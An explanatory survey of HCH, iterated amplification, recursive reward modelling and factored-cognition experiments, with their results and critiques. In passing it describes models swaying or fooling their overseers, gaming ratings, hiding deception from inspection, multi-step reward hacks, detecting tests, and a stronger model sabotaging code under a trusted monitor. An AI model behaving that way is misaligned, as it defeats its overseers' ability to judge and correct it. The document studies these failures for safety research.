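A commenter asked Christiano what the hardest problem HCH could solve would be if the tree had ten levels and each copy had a day to work and could ask ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion copies, which together think for about three million years. Christiano guessed that HCH could solve something "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't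 enough even to become fluent in calculus.

Zhu replies that a copy can make some progress on a question and pass it to another copy, so a line of copies can imitate one person thinking for a long time. If so, HCH can also imitate teams, companies and eventually something the size of the US economy. He accepts that weak HCH would struggle to design a rocket if Hugh knew no calculus. In strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in a shared memory, with the copies working on it like ants in a colony, but he is unsure how this would work in detail. To be useful, HCH only has to solve problems as well as a long-lived Hugh would, even if it doesn't resemble him. Whether it can depends on how well difficult thinking divides into short pieces, which people can test.

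The choice of person poses a separate problem. Harth describes HCH as a family of processes, one for each person and each length of time, which may give different answers. Christiano replies that anyone above some threshold of ability can reach any insight through a long enough chain of small steps, an idea he calls universality. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks that chimpanzees can't do this, but that most humans past a certain level of intelligence can.

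Zhu supports this with an estimate. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the estimate assumes that mistakes don't accumulate and uses an example whose steps can be checked. Two people could both be universal in this sense and still disagree forever about how to weigh risk against convenience. Zhu accepts that an assistant trained this way need not reach his conclusions, as long as it reasons in ways he would approve of.

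Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is more worried about systematic bias. He treats amplification and debate as shortcuts to a huge computation in which people examine every branch of a question. Safety depends on whether that full computation is safe, even with small changes, and on whether training produces something close to it. If people are biased in the same direction, the full computation itself is wrong, so better training won't fix it. His example is safety research done by AI, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. He thinks some methods could be made robust to certain kinds of systematic error. Every copy in HCH is Hugh, so asking more copies doesn't average out his biases.

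Hugh's copies could also end up pursuing a goal that none of them has. In Zhu's example, one group is asked to raise YouTube's revenue, decides that more views would help, and delegates the task of increasing views. The group that receives this task never hears about revenue, and it raises the total by counting every view three times. Hubinger mentions "memetic selection" as another possible source of unwanted goals, in which ideas spread through the tree because they make copies likely to pass them on. He thinks we should be able to prevent this, since HCH consists entirely of people and we can control what they do, but each person sees only a tiny part of the tree. Ought suggests letting copies inspect the record of the whole tree, but concedes that understanding a record that large may be as hard as the original problem.

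Christiano hopes that universality helps here too. If HCH as a whole could learn whatever any process inside it knew, it could recognise and stop any process pursuing its own ends. This kind of universality is a much stronger requirement than being able to prove any theorem eventually, and nobody has shown that a group of people can meet it. Zhu lists it as an open problem whether every task can be divided safely without creating "an aligned AGI built out of human transistors".

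Some people who still favour dividing up tasks now argue only that a team of weaker agents could catch a stronger agent that tried to mislead them. They no longer rely on HCH giving good verdicts.

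## The training loop of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification approximates HCH with one person and one model, which can start out knowing nothing. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, writes the scheme as a single line that a developer would repeat many times:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H is the person and A is the model. Amplify lets H call on many copies of A, and Distill trains a fast model to reproduce the result, which becomes the new A. In Cotra's example, H works as a personal assistant. One copy of A finds a time for the client's team meetings, another picks lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. In the next round, A learns to do alone what H and the copies did together.

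A commenter on Cotra's post worked out how fast the imagined team grows. If H consults two copies of the current model in each round and the first model is useless, the model trained in round one copies one person, the model trained in round two copies a group of three, and the model trained in round n copies a group of 2ⁿ − 1. After ten rounds of perfect copying, one model would do the work of 1,023 people.

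### ALBA's chain of agents

ALBA, which Christiano proposed in 2016, trains a series of separate agents. H first judges an agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on a reward model fitted to those judgments. The agent ends up less capable than H but much faster. H then spends, say, an hour on each judgment and can consult the agent thousands of times in that time. H and the agent together are a slow but stronger overseer, and they train a second agent that is as fast as the first and more capable. H then works with the second agent to train a third, and so on.

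Christiano wanted the extra cost of such a scheme to stay small, and he gave figures he would be happy with. Suppose that learning the reward function and making the agent safe on unfamiliar inputs slow training by 10%. Suppose also that training calls the overseer once for every 10,000 calls to the agent, and that each call to the overseer costs 1,000 times as much. The total overhead is then

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%

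Training a chain of agents also adds training time. If each agent takes a fifth as long to train as the next one, training all the earlier agents adds 25% to the time needed for the last. If they all take equally long, training a chain of ten takes ten times as long as training one agent.

A developer can avoid the chain by continuously training a single agent that also helps its own overseer. This is closer to how people normally train models, but it creates a new risk: the agent could learn to sway the overseer, who would then reward it for doing so. Christiano suggested letting H sometimes judge without the agent, or using an older version of the agent as the helper.

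### The person, the model and the stand-in

The 2018 algorithm uses a single model, which Christiano and colleagues call X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combined system of H and several copies of X. When it receives a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer A₁. H reads that answer before choosing the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, k, H gives a final answer A. The record of all this is a transcript:

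τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Training X requires far more answers than a person could produce this way. The algorithm therefore trains a second model, H′, to predict H's subquestions and final answer. H′ then takes H's place for most of the training.

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict what H asks and answers.
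3. H′ answers many more sampled questions with X's help, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains to give those final answers directly.

H takes part only in the first process. In the fourth, X sees the question and the final answer but not the steps between them, so it can find its own way to reach the answer. Christiano and colleagues expect X to learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient.

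H′ needs much less data than X because it only has to learn how H divides a question and combines the answers, while X answers the subquestions. But H's behavior depends on X's answers, which change as X trains. Early on, H mostly sees nonsense. Later, H sees good answers and uses them differently, which an H′ trained only on early transcripts would have had little chance to learn. The algorithm therefore keeps collecting new transcripts from H and retraining H′.

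X can improve only if H and the copies together do at least slightly better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, which is slow but does no harm in training. The 2018 experiments did not address whether real tasks can be divided in a way that gives even this small gain.

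### Computing the 13th power of a permutation

One of the experimental tasks shows the whole loop at work. A permutation σ is a rule that moves each item in a set to a new position, with no two items landing in the same place. Its 13th power, σ¹³, is the result of applying the rule 13 times. Take this permutation of the numbers 1 to 8:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

The question is where σ¹³ sends 1. H can look up a single step, such as σ(1) = 4, and always gets the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues call these lookups primitive questions. For anything longer, H has to ask X. Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H asks X where σ⁶ sends 1, asks X where σ⁶ sends the result, and then looks up one more step.

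| Step | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| H asks X for σ⁶(1) | X returns 7 (wrong) | X returns 3 |
| H asks X for σ⁶ of that number | X returns 2 (wrong) | X returns 8 |
| H looks up one more step | σ(2) = 8 | σ(8) = 5 |
| H's final answer | 8 (wrong) | 5 (right) |

H does the same thing in both columns. The early answer is wrong because X is guessing, and X then trains on it.

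Training still makes progress because H can answer the smallest questions without X. For σ³(1), H looks up 1 → 4, 4 → 7 and 7 → 2, and gets 2. X trains on many correct answers of this kind and learns to give squares and cubes directly. H can then get σ⁶(1) by asking X for two cubes: σ³(1) = 2 and σ³(2) = 3. Once X has learned powers 4 to 7 this way, H can use them for powers 8 to 15, which include the 13th. Two more steps like this reach the 63rd power, the highest in the experiment. By the end, X answers "σ¹³(1)?" with 5 without asking any subquestions.

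The example also shows why H′ is easy to train. H′ has no access to the permutation. It has to learn to halve the exponent, copy the last answer into the next question, and add a lookup when the exponent is odd. These steps are the same for every permutation, so a few thousand examples are enough.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the algorithm on five tasks of this kind. A short program played the part of H. They counted how often training called on it:

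| Task | Typical question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does σ¹³ send 1? | Ask for half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if x := f(y, z)? | Ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does this group of linked points have? | Ask for a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
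| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning on the same tasks used tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used at least 400 times fewer calls to H, even on its hardest task. Late in training, a single batch for the permutation task held 3,200 questions (50 permutations with 64 questions each), almost half as many as H answered in the whole run.

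Amplification reached about the same accuracy as supervised learning, with at most a modest increase in training steps. It took about twice as much computation per question, because producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. The system called X and H′ three to ten times each to produce an answer, then trained on that answer about ten times. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so training took no more wall-clock time.

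The researchers aimed to match supervised learning. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that amplification had less information, since it never saw a correct answer to a full question. The tasks all have known solutions so that the researchers could check X's answers, but they otherwise pretended not to know these solutions.

The problems started with 8 elements and grew to 64, with the size increasing whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. Supervised learning needed this gradual increase too. When X acted as helper, the system used an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable. The system also processed each permutation or graph once and reused the result for all the questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

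The shortest-path task differs from the others more than the table suggests. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question, gets a second candidate either from X or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to the goal. H is improving a guess by comparing it with another, rather than breaking the question into smaller ones, and X learns the improved guess. The task also shows why H′ has to keep learning. Early on, X usually names points that are not next to x, and H falls back on a random neighbour. H can compare two good candidates only once X has improved.

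### What the experiments left out

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications. The most important is that a program played H, so the results provide no evidence about whether people can divide real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when they do. OpenAI said it planned to use real people later, and gave the example of defending a computer network. A person might divide that task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. Further division would eventually produce questions a person can answer directly, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

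The researchers also chose problems with checkable answers, although the method is meant for problems without them. X learned by copying the combined system's answers, but Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important uses X would instead be trained to maximise a reward function learned from the combined system.

The last simplification concerns which questions to train on. X has to practise every subquestion that H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. If training covered only 13th powers, X would never learn 6th powers and H would get no useful help. For the permutation task, the researchers could choose a mixture of powers in which every subquestion came up often enough. For something like economic policy, nobody can list the subquestions in advance, so the designers would have to build the mixture during training.

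The experiments show that the loop can be stable. X's training targets depended on X itself, so it could have converged on wrong answers, but it learned the right ones in all five tasks. The conditions were favourable, since H's rules were always correct and its lookups never failed. X could therefore learn accurate answers to the simplest questions and build on them to answer harder ones. The paper also warned that realistic tasks might require H′ to be a high-quality language model, which was a serious obstacle in 2018 but is much less of one now.

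### The likeness to game-playing programs

Two research groups had already trained strong game players with almost the same loop. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls its version Expert Iteration. A fast neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves. A slow tree search, the expert, uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations and finds better moves. The apprentice then trains to predict the expert's choices, which makes the next search stronger.

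They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. An apprentice trained on plain tree search became about as good as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When this apprentice guided the search, the new version beat the old one in 97% of games, though it ran at half the speed. Giving the old search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. Most of the gain therefore came from better guidance, and iterated amplification relies on the same effect when H gets better helpers.

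AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a similar loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play with only the rules. After four hours of training it was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. The network produces move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

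(z − v)² − π · log p

Here π is the move probabilities from the search, and z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The second term trains the network to imitate the search, just as X is trained to imitate Amplifyᴴ(X). The first term trains it to predict z, which is determined by the rules of the game and has no counterpart in iterated amplification.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) presents AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for Christiano's method, with the network corresponding to X and the search to amplification. Commenters pointed out that a game of Go eventually has a winner even when both sides play badly, which provides an objective check on the network's judgments. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than his method and more likely to be stable. That difference was part of his reason for running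 the 2018 experiments.

Without an outside score, only the way H divides questions and recombines answers defines a good answer. Suppose the program playing H left out the extra step for odd powers, so that it counted two steps for a cube instead of three. The 6th power, made of two such cubes, would come to four steps, and the 13th power, made of two such 6th powers, would come to eight. X could learn these answers perfectly, and nothing in the training signal would reveal the mistake. In AlphaZero, a similar fault in the search would lead to lost games.

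The method is used for tasks like designing a transit system because nobody has a score for how good the result is. H's way of weighing costs against usefulness supplies one implicitly. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn these value judgments as it becomes competent, instead of having people first write down a goal and then train a capable agent to pursue it.

The comparison with Go has another limit. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, observes that people often don't separate alignment from capability in a Go program and measure its success on a single scale, playing strength. An assistant, however, can become more capable without becoming any more inclined to do what its user wants. Christiano accepts part of this in his 2017 post, where he writes that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not keep a system aligned, but letting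 a well-meaning system think for longer might.

### Imitation, approval or a learned reward

In the 2018 experiments, X learned by imitating the amplified overseer's answers. X can also learn from the overseer's ratings, as an approval-directed agent does, or from a reward model trained on those ratings.

Hubinger compares these versions, which he calls imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling. He judges each on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method has outer alignment if a model that pursued the training objective would be one we'd want. It has inner alignment if training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than one that has picked up some other goal and behaves well for the time being.

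Imitation does best on outer alignment, because perfect training would produce HCH, which at least makes the target clear. Hubinger expects imitation to suit tasks that consist mostly of thinking, such as making decisions, but not those that need fine motor control. The model can perform no better than HCH, so it won't solve any problems that need a flash of insight no tree of people could reproduce.

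Imitation also works poorly when the amplified overseer is much more capable than the model can be, a problem Christiano has reportedly raised. The model's closest copy of an excellent answer may be a bad answer. For example, a weak chess player who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice, but not the moves that follow it, loses a piece and gains nothing in return.

Approval-based amplification lets the model propose things that nobody in the tree would have thought of. People often recognise a good idea more easily than they produce one, so the model may learn faster from their ratings than from imitating them, and also get further. But perfect training now leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than to HCH. Each model is trained to win the approval of the person below it, who has the help of an older model. Some of those models might find worthless ideas that sound convincing,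 and the people persuaded by these ideas help to train the next model. People will notice if such ideas fail quickly in practice, but if they take years to fail, this version may look better than imitation for a long time.

Hubinger notes that one way to get HCH back could be for the overseer to decide on an answer before seeing the model's, then rate the model by how close it comes. This removes the model's opportunity to persuade the overseer, but it also means the overseer can no longer benefit from recognising ideas they would not have had themselves.

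### Recursive reward modelling

The version with a reward model comes from DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The user first trains an agent, A₁, with feedback in the ordinary way. A₁ then helps the user judge a second agent, A₂, which does a harder task, and A₂ in turn helps the user judge A₃. The helper can summarise large amounts of data, solve a smaller problem that the user has set aside, or examine the new agent's internal workings.

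Suppose a developer wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Rating each attempt would mean reading a whole book. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. These jobs are all simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the developer can train the helpers with ordinary feedback. An agent that writes research papers could have helpers that review the papers and check whether the experiments were done properly.

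The method depends on the assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it, but Leike and colleagues note that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking the agent for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

They also compare the method to statements in logic. With ordinary feedback, an agent proposes a plan and the user checks it, which resembles the statement "there is a plan x that works". With one helper, the process resembles "there is a plan x that holds up against every objection y". A₂ proposes the plan, A₁ produces the objection, and the user judges the two together. Each further helper adds another layer, and mathematicians can express almost any statement they care about with a finite number of layers. This suggests the method could cover a very wide range of tasks,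 provided each agent does its part well.

When a judgment is divided into parts, some aspect of the result may go unchecked, and then nothing constrains how the new agent handles it. A novel judged on plot, grammar, character and prose could still copy whole chapters from another book. Leike and colleagues propose having one agent list what to check and another look for what the list leaves out. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow in the next agent or whether training could reduce them.

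They regard recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. It is also similar to ALBA, which trained its agents on a learned reward, although Christiano says the DeepMind group developed recursive reward modelling mostly independently.

Hubinger distinguishes it from approval-based amplification, where approval applies to one step at a time. A reward model can reward the outcome of a whole task, so the agent can learn long strategies whose early steps look unpromising. This brings back the multi-step reward hacks that MONA was designed to prevent. Hubinger adds that if the agents in the tree each have goals for the final outcome, they might compete for control over it.

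| Criterion | Imitation | Approval | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Leads to HCH | Hard to analyse, and models may game the ratings | Hard to analyse, and may involve deceptive models |
| Inner alignment | Depends on detecting deception | Training also rewards fooling the person | Long-term rewards make checking harder |
| Training competitiveness | Good for tasks that are mostly thinking | May learn faster, since judging is easier than doing | Needs only feedback, and can handle long tasks |
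| Performance competitiveness | Limited to what HCH can do | Can go beyond human ideas, or produce merely persuasive ones | Can also learn long-term strategies |

None of the three provides inner alignment by itself, so Hubinger adds a check in which the amplified overseer looks inside the model for signs of deception. The overseer can inspect the model at intervals, but this may be too late if the model has already learned to hide something. Alternatively, training can continuously penalise whatever the overseer finds, but this may teach the model to pass the inspection without being safe. He thinks it may be easier to check for a simpler property called myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. Myopia is a natural property to look for when training uses imitation or single-step approval,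 but much less so when it rewards the outcome of a whole task.

Developers can also combine objectives. In another of Hubinger's proposals, the model learns both to imitate the amplified overseer and to help that overseer score well in some environment, such as a debate. If training gradually shifts all the weight to imitation, the target becomes HCH again. A developer could instead let the model pursue the score as long as the model stays within a set distance of HCH. The safety of this approach depends on how the developer measures that distance and whether HCH would still behave well after small changes.

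## Whether judgment can be divided into small parts

The training loop works only if a person with several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy alone. Write V for the quality of a system's answers on the questions that matter and X, as before, for the model. The assumption is then

V(Amplifyᴴ(X)) > V(X)

and it has to hold for the X of every round, not only the first.

This is much weaker than saying that division of labour is efficient. A firm that got only 10% more work from ten people than from one would lose money on the extra staff. A gain that small is enough for amplification, because developers need the extra copies only to produce training answers.

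Keeping the improvement going is harder. Suppose that amplification raises quality by 10% each round and distillation loses 4% of the result. Each round then multiplies quality by 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056, and ten rounds add about 72%. If distillation loses 10%, each round multiplies quality by 0.99 and the model slowly gets worse. The loop can also stall when distillation is perfect, because a person who can improve on a weak model may have nothing to add to a strong one. If the gain halves every round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never passes about 21%.

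Some questions clearly divide well. For example, someone deciding where to live knows the criteria in advance, and checking crime or prices in one neighbourhood is a self-contained task.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that difficult thinking in general can be done in many short, mostly independent pieces. Ought tested this with people because the language models of the time could not do this kind of reasoning.

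### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought (2018) started a short project called Relay to see how people divide up work when they don't have to arrange it as a tree of questions and answers. Between September and November of that year, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems to be solved with short programs. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

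The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or about 13 to 60 hours for all 40. The comparison is rough, because nobody tested the programmers working alone and the players spread their effort thinly. Only 25 of the problems passed through more than five people. Players might also have improved with practice.

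The longest chain had 41 people. They made good progress, but they never fixed one wrong line of code because nobody could learn enough about the program in ten minutes to find it. On another problem, a player opened a ten-page document and needed the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Doing such a job requires no knowledge of the full problem, but someone has to understand the problem well enough to see that the job would help.

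### Judging arguments one step at a time

In Relay, each participant passed work to the next. Ought's other tool, Mosaic, organized work into the tree structure of HCH, in which each participant sees only one question. Ought first had people use Mosaic to divide up whole tasks, and found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019, Ought switched to having people divide up the evaluation of answers that someone else had produced.

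Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their skill from small pieces. Evaluation also suits machine learning better, because a model can learn from it which of two imperfect answers is better, while a demonstration shows only what a good answer looks like.

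In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, offered different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge with the same reading limit chose between their answers and could ask further questions before choosing. Any quotation from the review had to be accurate.

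After several months, Ought had not shown that the honest expert wins reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but most of the strategies suited only this game. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. The trees also grew too large again. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for over two months without answering the original question. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts explored only one path down the tree and conceded the rest.

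Ought also tested whether a language model could learn to divide problems into parts. It trained GPT-2 on human examples of breaking up estimation problems. For example, the number of cells in a very small frog can be estimated by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's divisions matched the human ones 15% of the time. A similar system, which split up complicated factual questions and looked up the parts on Google, answered about 30% of them correctly. Ought called this weak evidence that the approach was promising.

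The next experiment, which Ought (2020) reported, dropped the questioning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and wrote a short argument for the claim whether it was true or false. Quotations from the review supported the claim directly in the shallower version, while in the deeper one they supported subclaims, which supported the claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was. An argument passed only if every step passed.

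| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the arguments seem to have helped. However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and separately for each row. For the deepest arguments, the best rule relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. With the median judge and a stricter cutoff, accuracy on the same arguments fell to 55%. Ought also says the results do not establish a difference between the two kinds of argument, although the hope for larger trees depends on depth making a difference.

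The rule was so delicate because judges who read the same few lines often came to opposite conclusions. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, at least four for each step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, including most of the steps in arguments for false claims.

If every step must pass, judges are more likely to reject a sound argument the longer it is. If they correctly pass each sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an argument with five sound steps will pass only 59% of the time. Dividing an argument further therefore helps only if the smaller steps are easier to judge.

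Dividing the judgment into small parts caused many of the errors. In one case, the expert supported the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting places where the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have known that the critic was mocking immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no 200-character quotation was enough to show it. In other cases, a true claim was hard to support. A critic can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that, so someone arguing for the true claim has nothing short to quote.

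Judges also found it hard to notice what an argument left out. Another false argument concluded that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread. Its subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread despite a ban in China. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and the review had no sentence stating what the argument lacked.

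Ought wanted to go on to deeper trees and whole collections of books, but instead turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on the language model GPT-3. jungofthewon, the forum name of Ought's chief operating officer, described early uses such as sorting a list of organisations into companies, non-profits and government bodies. A later aim was to pick out the fifty or so relevant papers from the thousands that a systematic review has to consider. Ought still divided up the reasoning, now mainly to keep it visible. Small models that each do a known job are easier to check than one large system trained only on its final output. When someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, jungofthewon was not sure whether anyone outside Elicit was.

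### Summarising a book from summaries of its parts

The largest early test with a trained model came from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut the book into sections and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries, the model summarised the result, and this continued until one summary of the whole book remained. The model learned first from summaries people wrote, then from people's choices between pairs of its own summaries. People could give this feedback after reading one section, or the summaries of a few sections, without reading the whole book.

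The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020. People who had read each book rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Roughly 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, about the average for a human summary, and roughly 15% got a 5. Most of its summaries were clearly worse than a person's. They usually contained important events but often read like a list rather than a coherent account of the story.

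A fixed division could easily have this effect. Whoever summarises chapter 3 does not know which of its details will matter in chapter 30, and nobody higher up can recover a detail the summary omits. The model saw summaries of earlier text but not of later text. In HCH, the person at the top could ask a copy to reread chapter 3 with a particular question in mind, so the experiment tested a more rigid scheme than the one Christiano proposed. It is also hard to tell how much of the weakness came from the division and how much from GPT-3. Models can now read an entire novel at once, so developers no longer need to divide the book for the model's sake, but people who have not read the book still need some way to judge the summary.

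### Knowledge that builds up in one mind

Some critics expect factored cognition to fail however well people organise it. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in 2018 what a very large number of thinkers could achieve if each lived for only a day, started out knowing arithmetic, and was clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He set the limit at a day because, as he understood the scheme, a model has to learn from many examples of people at work, and nobody can collect enough examples that last a month each.

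Yudkowsky asked how such thinkers could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information from the Hessian, an enormous table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the error changes, without calculating the whole table. He chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. Describing a second derivative as acceleration doesn't enable an engineer who has never learned calculus to work with it.

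He argues that a day is too short if the thinkers have to understand what they are building. If they don't have to understand it, they could succeed by mechanically carrying out the steps of an intelligent program, but then their good intentions would have no effect on what the program does. He compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces fluent Chinese replies. That person cannot use the room to order the meal they want, because they don't know what the replies mean.

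This dilemma also applies to Hubinger's proofs about HCH, because the copies in those proofs simulate a computer and no copy has to understand the result.

Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects that even people who each have only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers. He also agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search for solutions. His case for safety rests on avoiding the specific optimisation pressures that he thinks cause harmful behaviour, not on the claim that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He wants to start with weak agents that are free of these pressures, combine the agents in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thinks the disagreement over whether this leaves enough ways to become more capable is about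 how far thinking can be divided, and he proposed to settle it by experiment on simple tasks.

Distillation answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. The helpers in a later round are not beginners, because the model has learned from every earlier round and could know calculus by then. AI systems now prove theorems far harder than anything in this example, which shows that a trained model can hold such knowledge, but they did not get it by coordinating pupils who knew only arithmetic. The reason for using short pieces was to let a person with a day to work follow the reasoning, and that person can no longer do so if the expertise is in the model.

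Christiano raised a version of this problem himself in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and listed several obstacles that might be fatal. One was that some important parts of thinking may be "too big to safely learn from a human, yet can't be safely decomposed". A commenter gave the example of creative insight, where someone works on a problem for months and then the solution suddenly comes to them. They can't observe how their mind built up the right way of seeing the problem, so they don't know what to ask a copy to do.

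Experience with engineering teams also suggests that some work is hard to divide. Ten people who design a product together spend much of their time explaining things to one another, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, or the discovery that the customer needs something else. If a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time instead, probably none of them would understand the product well enough to notice such solutions. Critics grant that production lines and competitive markets divide work very well. But amplification has to divide every subquestion too, and a single important one that can't be divided can spoil the answer.

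More hopeful people reply that copies of a model, unlike employees, have no careers to protect and can all use a good way of coordinating once one is found. The number of copies the process represents can also double with every round, so it could use strategies that no human organisation is large enough to try. On this view, nobody should have expected small groups of strangers to succeed in Ought's experiments, and their failure is weak evidence about larger trees. That may be true, but then experiments with people can hardly count against the hypothesis. The critics answer that organisations usually work less well as they grow, even when everyone in them means well.

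### When the pieces are still matters of judgment

Dividing a task does not help much if the parts are as hard to judge as the whole. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this is true of alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe to use. Some of this work, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear standards, but other parts are what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

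Suppose researchers divide a new model's safety assessment into five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%. If they all fail for the same reason, for instance because the model detects that it is being tested, the chance is 20%, about 600 times higher. Five people could each check one test perfectly and still not know which figure is right. Someone also has to judge how the tests are related, which is not part of checking any one of them.

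Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling may fail here because they offer no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. They expect the correlations to be stronger among AI agents than among human researchers, since agents often share weights, training methods and data. Amplification is especially vulnerable to correlated errors because its helpers are copies of one model. Training on human approval adds to the problem because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

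Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often divided research goes wrong. Scientists have often recovered from shared errors. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The worry in alignment is that people might discover such an error only after deploying a dangerous model.

*Factor(T,U)* (Sandoval and Rushing, 2025) divides programming tasks to make sabotage harder to hide, which is a less demanding goal than letting weak workers do what strong ones can. A weaker model that the developer trusts splits a task into parts. A stronger model, which might be malicious, writes each part without seeing the whole task, and the trusted model then checks the assembled program. Sabotage was easier to catch this way than when the stronger model wrote the whole program, but the programs were less useful and took longer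 to produce.

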